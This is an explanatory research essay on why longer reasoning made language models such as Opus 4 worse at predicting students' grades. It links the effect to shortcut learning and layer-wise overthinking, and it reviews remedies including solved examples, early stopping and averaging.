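A closer test would use another prediction task with several plausible features, such as predicting house prices or recovery times. Researchers could then check whether the same models again give less weight to the most informative feature as they reason longer.

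## Comparison with shortcut learning in earlier neural networks

Well before developers trained models to reason in writing, researchers knew that a neural network could score highly on a test while relying on the wrong feature. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass around them and fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) attribute many such failures to shortcuts, which they define as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

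### Why ordinary test data can't reveal a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the positions changed, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by position rather than appearance.

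At least three rules fit the training images: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so both contain the same coincidences. Rules that give the same answer for every image in the dataset get the same test score. A larger test set of the same kind doesn't help, because telling the rules apart requires images for which they give different answers.

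An overfitted rule works on the training images but, unlike a shortcut, fails on ordinary test images, so researchers notice it. People intend the network to use shape, but nothing in the training images makes shape the right rule.

### Waterbirds: the background predicts the bird

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

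The researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet50, to tell the two kinds of bird apart. They then measured its accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background. These are the results on test images, in percent:

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one pass through the data | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| Standard, 300 passes | 97.3 | 60.0 |
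| Focused on the worst group, one pass | 93.2 | 86.0 |

Classifying images by background alone would give 95% accuracy on average and 0% for birds on the unusual background. After one pass through the training data, the network's accuracy was close to those figures. The average barely reflects errors in small groups because it weights each group by its share of the training data. If the worst group after 300 passes was waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the images, its 40% error rate lowered the average by only about half a percentage point.

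Longer training raised accuracy in the worst group from 6.7% to 60%. By then the network classified every training image correctly, including the birds on unusual backgrounds, so it had probably memorised some of those images instead of learning what the birds have in common.

The last row shows group DRO, which minimises the loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss. Someone must first identify the misleading feature and label the groups. Even then, the result may not hold if the makeup of a group changes. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the minority group, most of the existing methods it tested lost a notable amount of accuracy in the worst-performing group.

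### HANS: shared words predict the inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer called the judge", but a model that only checks whether the first sentence contains every word of the second would predict that it does. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote a test set called HANS to detect whether models use this rule or two narrower versions of it. The rules give the right answer for half of its 30,000 sentence pairs and the wrong answer for the other half.

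The models had learned from MNLI, a collection of 392,702 training pairs. Of these, 2,158 support the word-overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the first sentence contains a negation, and a model can handle these by learning a separate rule about negation. The overlap rule is right in about 94% of the remaining cases. Getting all 261 exceptions wrong would lower a model's accuracy on the training data by less than 0.1 percentage points.

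BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84.1% on the ordinary MNLI test but 0% on HANS pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. Crowdworkers got 76% of a sample of HANS right and did about equally well whether or not the first sentence implied the second, so the difficulty of the sentences can't explain why BERT's errors were one-sided.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs with the same structures as HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly to 84.4%. BERT could therefore learn to use word order, but the original data rarely required it to. The researchers then left out the pairs in which a passive sentence implies the other sentence, but kept those in which it doesn't. BERT got every pair of the omitted kind wrong, probably because it had learned a new shortcut of assuming that a passive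 sentence never implies its active counterpart.

### Why training favours the easy cue

Standard training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss. An easy cue that is usually right reduces the loss quickly, which leaves little error for a better but harder cue to correct.

A small invented model shows how this works. Let $y$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background $x_b$ is 1 for water and −1 for land, and agrees with $y$ in 95% of images. The bird's shape is always right but faint, so $x_s = 0.2y$. The model computes a score

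$$f = w_b x_b + w_s x_s$$

and gives "waterbird" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-f})$. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent minimises the average of the cross-entropy loss $\log(1+e^{-yf})$.

Each image pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. If this probability is $q_1$ for birds on their usual background and $q_2$ for the others, the average pulls are

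$$P_b = 0.95\,q_1 - 0.05\,q_2, \qquad P_s = 0.2\,(0.95\,q_1 + 0.05\,q_2).$$

| Stage | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | Pull on the background weight | Pull on the shape weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.100 |
| After learning the background | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.019 |

At first, the background weight grows 4.5 times as fast as the shape weight. If we ignore the little that the model has learned about shape by then, the background weight stops growing at $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$, where the model gives a probability of 95% to the bird that matches the background. At that point, the shape weight is growing 81% more slowly than it did at the start.

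If a cue agrees with the label in a share $p$ of cases, the pull on shape falls from 0.1 to $0.4\,p(1-p)$. With 99% agreement it would be 0.004, and with perfect agreement it would approach zero.

With a step size of 1, the model needs about 600 steps before it classifies waterbirds on land correctly. Without backgrounds, it would classify every bird correctly after one step. Shape is a strong enough cue to learn, but the background removes most of the training signal for learning it.

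### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, because frequent features deprive rarer ones of the gradient they need. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and $z_j^*$ the response of the fully trained network to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

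$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0.$$

Strengthening one feature makes the trained network respond less to the other. The paper proves this for very wide networks that sort inputs into two classes, when the two features differ in strength and training couples them, as it does when the same examples contain both. As a remedy, the paper proposes penalising large output scores instead of large weights. According to its theory, this lets the network learn each feature independently.

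Simplicity bias is the related tendency of standard training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. In one experiment, they placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Either half was enough to classify the image, but the networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits between images reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference.

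Shah and colleagues also built artificial datasets in which a network could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simplest feature, but 100% using more complex ones. The networks still relied only on the simplest feature. Results on more natural data are less extreme, since the Waterbirds network must have learned something about the birds to classify 60% of its worst group correctly.

### Right answers that later layers spoil

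Shortcut learning is about what a network learns in training. Two other studies are closer to the grades experiment because they track a single answer as the network does more computation.

An ordinary image network passes every picture through all its layers, so there is no reasoning budget to vary. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six small classifiers to such networks, at points between 15% and 90% of the total computation. They trained only these classifiers, not the original networks. Each classifier gives the answer the network could have reached by the point where it is attached.

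One network, VGG-16, correctly identified 59% of images in a test with 200 kinds of object. For 75% of the images, either the final answer or at least one internal answer was right. So for 16% of the images, the network had a right internal answer but gave a wrong final one. Kaya and colleagues call this the destructive effect of overthinking. This effect accounted for up to half of all errors across the networks and datasets they tested.

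As with the cut reasoning traces, counting answers that were right at some point ignores wrong answers that were later corrected. Luck is a smaller problem, because six random guesses among 200 options would include the right one only about 3% of the time. The most accurate internal classifier in VGG-16 scored 59.3%, barely above the full network's 58.6%, and the other three networks were most accurate at their final layer, so the extra layers corrected about as many answers as they made wrong, or more. In the grades task, by contrast, the average error of several models rose with longer reasoning.

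The researchers suggest that early layers recognise whatever is most prominent, while later ones pick up fine details that can mislead. For one picture of a banana, the first internal classifier used the overall shape and labelled it correctly, but the final layer relied on the exposed tip and labelled it "ice cream". This resembles how Opus 4 reasoned that student 471's nine hours of physical activity would exhaust him. However, the explanation for the image network is a hypothesis based on a small number of pictures.

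In one case from the same study, average accuracy did collapse. An attacker can train a network to answer "dog" whenever an image has a small white square in the corner. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final layer 12%. The network had learned the misleading cue during training, but the cue changed most answers only in the last part of the computation.

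Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for a similar effect in language models in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave the models up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, with labels that were either correct or consistently swapped (for example, every positive review was labelled negative). They then used the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout to the activations in its earlier layers.

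In early layers, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples. In GPT-J, the two diverged between the 13th and 14th layers on almost every dataset, and with wrong examples accuracy then fell. The researchers also switched off the late layers altogether. These are the average accuracies over 14 datasets, in percent:

| Model | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, late layers off | Right examples, full model | Right examples, late layers off |
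|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

The gain for GPT-J is large. The gain for GPT-NeoX is smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance.

In GPT-J, switching off only the late attention heads worked almost as well as removing whole layers, while switching off only the late MLP neurons had almost no effect. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to heads that attend to the labels of similar examples and copy them. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the gap between right and wrong examples by an average of 39%.

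Copying swapped labels may not be a mistake, since a user who labels 40 reviews the wrong way round might want the model to continue the pattern. It also has a different cause from the errors in the zero-shot grades task, where the prompt contains no grades to copy.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Developers fix a network's depth when they design it, but users can ask a reasoning model for a longer trace. Gema and colleagues suggest that current training may inadvertently reward models for using extra test-time computation in the wrong way.

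Test-time scaling leaves the model's weights fixed (*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, 2026), so a longer trace can't give the model a lasting new association.

Fu and colleagues edited models to make them ignore irrelevant statements in maths problems, and they explicitly link the errors these statements cause to shortcut learning. They point out that most earlier work on removing spurious correlations dealt with models that output a single label. The source of an error is harder to find in a long reasoning trace.

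Their results also suggest that working an irrelevant fact into a solution involves more of the network than copying a label, which may need little more than attention to earlier text. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, editing only attention heads raised accuracy on altered problems from 46.1% to 55.6%, and editing only MLP neurons raised it to 59.0%, so the neurons seem to be involved as well.

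### How the grades task compares

| | Waterbirds and HANS | Late layers | Grades task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the bad cue comes from | Training data for the same task | Training, or wrong examples in the prompt | Probably general beliefs from training |
| When it takes effect | Whenever the network answers | In the last part of the computation | For Opus 4, mostly as soon as it starts to reason |
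| Main evidence | Near-zero accuracy where cue and label disagree | Answers read out at several depths, and the effect of removing heads | Correlations between features and predictions, and a few printed traces |
| How to detect it | Test cases that break the cue | Comparing early and late answers | Comparing predictions at several reasoning budgets |
| What helps | Training on exceptions, or on the worst group | Stopping early or removing heads | Solved examples in the prompt |

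The first row is the main reason to treat the grades result as a continuation of shortcut learning. Opus 4's beliefs about sleep and stress presumably came from training, as shortcuts do. The failure is also of a familiar kind, where an association that holds in one place fails in another. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken the scan, for instance from a metal token in the image, and using that hospital's pneumonia rate. This worked for the hospitals in its training data but not for new ones. The health advice about sleep may likewise hold for other students.

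But a shortcut also has to work well under the usual conditions, and nobody has shown this for the grades task. The term "shortcut" is only an analogy here until someone finds that longer reasoning improves predictions where sleep does matter.

Researchers could test the link to training more directly by fine-tuning two copies of an open-weight model on different invented texts about students. One copy's texts could present sleep as crucial to good grades, and the other's as irrelevant. If long traces retrieve learned associations, only the copy trained on the first set should give sleep more weight when it reasons for longer. If both copies shifted equally, the habit of commenting on every feature would be the more likely cause.

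One objection to the comparison is that networks usually rely on shortcuts at first. After one pass through the Waterbirds data, the network relied almost entirely on the background, and it improved with further training. Opus 4's predictions, by contrast, were best when it answered immediately and got worse when it reasoned for longer.

This objection confuses the order in which a network learns cues with the order in which it uses them. The white square shows that a cue from training can take effect late in an answer. Opus 4 also relied on bad cues when it answered without reasoning, since the earlier estimates suggest that it already penalised stress heavily.

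A more serious difference is that shortcut learning usually makes a network use too few features. Gradient starvation and simplicity bias explain why a network ignores the shape of a bird once it can classify most training images by their background. Opus 4 did the reverse, giving less weight to the one feature that was sufficient and more to others that added nothing. A model also isn't minimising a loss while it writes a trace, so the mechanism in the two-feature calculation can't operate there.

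The closest thing to a simple cue in the grades task is the belief that students who study more get better grades, and that belief is correct in this dataset. Some remedies for shortcut learning push a network to use all the available information, which is roughly what Opus 4 did when it went through the student's record line by line.

Shortcut learning can therefore help explain where Opus 4's beliefs about sleep and stress came from, but not why reasoning increased the influence of sleep. The image networks whose later layers responded to misleading details are a closer precedent for this increase, although their average accuracy collapsed only when an attacker had added the detail.

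## What reduces the shift

Of the remedies Gema and colleagues tried on the grades task, solved examples worked best. Telling models they did not need to use their whole reasoning budget helped some of them a little. Other researchers have developed many ways to shorten reasoning, but have tested them mostly on questions with a single right answer.

### Solved examples

With 8 or 16 example students in the prompt, every model's error was lower than without examples. Eight of the nine models also showed a flat trend in both the controlled and natural setups. With 16 examples, Opus 4's predictions followed study hours more closely and the misleading features less closely at every reasoning budget.

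Student 1308, whose record appeared earlier, shows how the examples help. She sleeps little and reports high stress, so ordinary health advice would suggest a poor grade, but her real grade is 8.98. Opus 4 picked out three of the example students as similar to her:

| Student | Study hours | Sleep hours | Stress | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1308 | 9.5 | 5.4 | High | 8.98 (hidden) |
| 1963 | 9.4 | 5.2 | High | 8.98 |
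| 1624 | 9.5 | 7.8 | High | 9.28 |
| 427 | 9.0 | 7.9 | High | 8.4 |

With a reasoning budget of zero, Opus 4 predicted 8.7. With the largest budget, it chose student 1963 as the closest match and predicted 8.9. Gema and colleagues label the longer trace "incorrect", although its answer is closer to the real grade.

Opus 4 still speculated about the other features, writing in the longer trace that less sleep might slightly reduce the benefit of studying. But its answer stayed within a tenth of a point of student 1963's grade. After similar remarks about student 471, in a prompt without examples, the prediction was more than two points too low.

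Copying the most similar student worked unusually well here. Predictions from a straight line based on study hours are off by about 0.51 points in this dataset, because grades vary among students who study equally long. Two students with identical records would typically differ by $0.51 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.72$ points, so copying a single perfect match is hardly better than always guessing the average, which is off by 0.75. Averaging three perfect matches would reduce the error to about 0.59. The three students in the table average 8.89, so Opus 4's answer of 8.9 is also consistent with averaging all three.

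Examples also show the model what a typical grade is. The average grade of sixteen random students is usually within about 0.2 points of the true average. Some of the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with the features. Researchers could measure how much by adding only the average grade to a zero-shot prompt.

The flat trends may also look slightly better than they are, because Opus 4 reasoned about student 1308 in its visible answer even with a reasoning budget of zero. If it often did this, raising the budget above zero added less reasoning with examples than without them.

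The exception is probably o3-mini, although the paper contradicts itself on this point. According to the summary table, even with examples, its predictions got worse with longer reasoning in the controlled setup, and one appendix reports the same for all three setups. Gema and colleagues write on their project page only that examples "largely" correct the behaviour. Examples still lowered o3-mini's error overall. The researchers could not read its reasoning traces, so it is unclear why the trend remained.

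### Examples from the wrong group

Examples help only if they resemble the cases the model has to predict. Gema and colleagues tested this with a version of the dataset that contained a Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship reverses when several groups are combined. Study hours had a correlation of 0.63 with grades overall, but about −0.96 within each group.

Here is a small invented case:

| Group | Study hours | Grades |
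|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 8, 7, 6 |

Within each group, every extra hour of study goes with a grade one point lower. But students in group B study more and get higher grades, so the overall correlation is 0.54.

These are the errors that Gema and colleagues found in their version:

| Examples come from | RMSE |
|---|---|
| The same group as the student | 0.2 to 0.25 |
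| A mixture of groups | 0.5 to 0.65 |
| A different group | 1.2 to 1.5 |

The errors hardly changed as reasoning grew from 100 to 20,000 tokens. Examples prevented inverse scaling here too, but with examples from a different group, the predictions were far off at every length.

The invented case shows why longer reasoning can't fix this. Suppose all the examples come from group A, and the model has to predict the grade of a student who studies for six hours. The grade is 1 if the pattern in group A continues and 7 if the student belongs to group B. If the prompt doesn't indicate the student's group, it is the same in both cases, so the model's possible traces and answers are also the same. If both cases are equally likely, the best the model can do is guess 4 and miss by 3 points.

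More generally, if $y$ is the real grade, $x$ the prompt and $\hat{y}$ the prediction, then for a model with fixed weights

$$I(y;\hat{y}) \le I(y;x),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The model produces its trace from the prompt, its weights and random draws, so the trace can't reveal more about this student's grade than the prompt does.

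Longer reasoning could help a model make better use of the information it has. With mixed examples, it might identify groups among the students, but the results show no evidence of this. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports a similar limit for factual questions. Across 14 models, more test-time compute did not consistently improve accuracy, and longer reasoning sometimes added invented details to support a wrong first answer.

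Anyone choosing examples should therefore take them from the same course, year and kind of student as the cases to be predicted.

### Making the budget optional

The cautioned setup's softer wording, which makes the reasoning budget optional, reduced the harm for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Gema and colleagues suggest that it helps these models avoid exploring the features too much.

The change in wording did little for OpenAI's models. With no examples, o3-mini still got worse with larger reasoning budgets, o4-mini stayed stable, and o3's pattern was much the same under both wordings.

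The softer wording can also make results worse on other tasks. In the appendix's logic puzzle results, o3-mini and o4-mini improved with larger budgets when told to use them fully, but got worse when the budget was optional. o3 declined with larger budgets when told to use them fully, but stayed stable when the budget was optional. Removing the instruction to use every token is a sensible first step for a simple prediction, but it isn't a safe general rule.

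### Stopping early

Many methods stop a trace once the model seems to have its answer, which can save a lot of text. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked five models for a trial answer after each step and found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one.

The methods differ in how they decide when to stop:

- **Confidence.** DEER, the method in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025), pauses at words such as "Wait", asks for a trial answer and stops if the model gives that answer's tokens a high enough average probability.
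- **Agreement.** Dynasor-CoT, which *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes, asks for an answer at regular intervals, for example every 64 tokens, and stops when several answers agree.
- **Internal activity.** A small classifier reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether it can stop. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), this saved about 24% of the tokens while accuracy slipped from 88.6% to 88.2%. *ROM* (2026) shortened responses by 28% to 77% and matched or improved accuracy in 22 of 25 settings.

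In *LYNX*, Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) also used internal activations, and tested their method on commonsense questions as well as maths. It used up to 70% fewer tokens on the commonsense questions, with slightly better accuracy.

There seems to be no published test of these methods on a prediction task with uninformative features. The closest is a comparison by Fu and colleagues on maths problems with an added irrelevant statement. They tested DEER and budget forcing alongside SEAL, which steers the model's activations as it reasons, and Chain of Draft, which asks for very short steps:

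| Method | Accuracy on original problems | Accuracy on altered problems | Change in tokens on altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 53.7% | |
| Budget forcing | 65.3% | 62.4% | −46.5% |
| DEER | 66.4% | 62.6% | −36.7% |
| SEAL | 67.8% | 62.7% | −27.0% |
| Chain of Draft | 52.2% | 51.0% | −39.5% |

On altered problems, DEER and SEAL did almost exactly as well as a fixed limit, so their more complicated rules added little there. Chain of Draft lowered accuracy on both kinds of problem, which shows that shortening the text isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy. The weight edit described earlier did better than all four methods on altered problems.

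Stopping early would not prevent most of the shift in Opus 4, because most of it happened as soon as the model started to reason. A better approach would be to decide whether to reason at all, which *The Zero-Step Thinking* treats as a harder version of early stopping. A limit on reasoning length might be more useful for models like o3-mini, since o3-mini's error kept growing as its traces got longer.

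Agreement and confidence also don't show that a prediction is right. The correlation between Opus 4's predicted grades and sleep soon levelled off, so a rule that stops reasoning once predictions agree could settle on a stable but biased grade. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models were overconfident, especially when wrong, and became more so the longer they reasoned.

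Stopping a model once its answer stops changing can increase harmful overthinking, where the model is right at some point but wrong at the end. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped vision-language models after five unchanged answers in a row, average length fell from 17.2 to 8.9 steps, but the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Presumably, the models had sometimes corrected a mistake in the later steps that were cut.

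### Adapting the limit to the model and question

A fixed limit on reasoning length that suits one model may be too short for another. *DyCon* (2026) measured how far into a reasoning trace the right answer first appears. The median was about 33% for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. *DyCon* therefore argues for a limit that adapts to the model and question.

To see how well an adaptive rule could do, researchers need to know the best stopping point. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cuts a finished trace after each step and generates several answers from every cut. If $P(k)$ is the share of right answers after $k$ steps, the best stopping point is

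$$k^* = \min\left\{k : P(k) = \max_j P(j)\right\}.$$

If the shares of right answers after zero to four steps are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the best point is after two steps. On the grades task, researchers could instead choose the point with the smallest average error. But finding this point requires the real grades, so it can serve as a benchmark for stopping rules but can't be used on new students.

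### Training for shorter traces

Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly. *CALM* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including length penalties and a token limit during training. *CALM*'s own method needs no training and lowers the probability of words that typically prolong reasoning as the model writes.

*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that training removed inverse scaling, though in models that answer questions about audio. The untrained model's performance collapsed with longer reasoning. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with traces of only about 35 to 40 tokens. The reward therefore seems to have removed the collapse, while the penalty mainly shortened the traces.

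*Know When to Stop* (2026) also suggests that length is only part of the problem. When a small reasoning model worked on competition maths, traces that led to wrong answers contained more repeated calculations and self-contradictions than traces of similar length that led to right answers. The paper therefore uses training that gives separate credit to different segments of a trace.

When a model predicts students' grades, a length penalty could teach it to reason in fewer words but still predict lower grades for students who sleep little. Training on predictions with known outcomes would more directly address how much weight the model gives to factors such as sleep, but the model might then learn the quirks of one dataset.

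### Averaging several short answers

A user can request several short answers and combine them instead of requesting one long trace. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls this parallel scaling, in contrast to sequential scaling, which refines a single line of reasoning. Sixteen traces of 1,000 tokens use about as many reasoning tokens as one trace of 16,000.

Averaging reduces only random variation between runs, so it can't remove a bias that all the answers share. Suppose such variation makes up half of the variance in Opus 4's predictions without reasoning. Averaging five predictions for each student would then raise their correlation with real grades from 0.30 to about 0.39, and averaging any number could raise it only to 0.42. Study hours alone have a correlation of 0.73 with grades. Averaging also wouldn't remove the penalty for stress that Opus 4 seems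 to apply even without reasoning.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* concludes that extra computation works best when the attempts are diverse and there is a reliable way to combine them. Using several models would add diversity but may not help much here, because Gema and colleagues found a bias towards sleep and stress across the models they examined.

The median is safer than the mean when a model occasionally gives an absurd answer. If R1 answered 7, 7.2, 7.5, 8 and, by mistake, the student number 1308, the mean would be about 268, but the median would be 7.5.

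Nobody seems to have tested averaging on the grades task, although the three existing runs at each budget in the controlled setup would be enough for a first comparison.

### A test to run before choosing a budget

Anyone who uses a language model for predictions like these can check for the shift with a few hundred past cases whose outcomes are known:

1. **Run the same cases at several budgets.** Include no reasoning, or the lowest effort level if the model always reasons, and at least three longer settings. Keep the rest of the prompt the same, repeat each run a few times and record the actual length of the traces. Use realistic prompts with any extra documents they would normally contain, because distracting text can reverse the effect of longer reasoning, as *Lost in the Noise* found.
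2. **Compare the errors case by case.** For each case, average the size of the error over the repeated runs at each budget, then subtract the short budget's figure from the long one's. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 points over 200 cases, their average has a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.03$, so a difference of more than about 0.06 is unlikely to be chance. Compare the average predictions too, since longer reasoning may simply make them all lower.
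3. **Regress the predictions on all the features together, separately for each budget.** Do the same for the real outcomes. Correlations with one feature at a time can be misleading, as they were for stress in Opus 4's predictions. If the weight on an informative feature shrinks with longer reasoning while the weight on a useless one grows, the model is shifting.
4. **Compare the model with a one-feature rule.** Fit a straight line to the most informative feature using one part of the data, and compare its error with the model's on the rest.

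The third step needs care with the grades data because the hours spent on the five activities always add up to 24. Adding 1 to the weight of every activity and subtracting 24 from the constant would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the regression has no unique answer. Leaving out one activity solves this. If physical activity is left out, the weight on study hours is the change in the prediction when a student replaces an hour of exercise with an hour of study.

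In the fourth step, zero-shot Opus 4 would fail at every reasoning budget. Even with the average and spread of its predictions corrected, its RMSE would be at least 0.72, compared with about 0.51 for the line based on study hours. Reducing the budget would improve its predictions, but the line would still be much better. If solved examples bring the model's error below the line's, repeating the test on students from another course or year would show whether the examples work beyond the group they came from.
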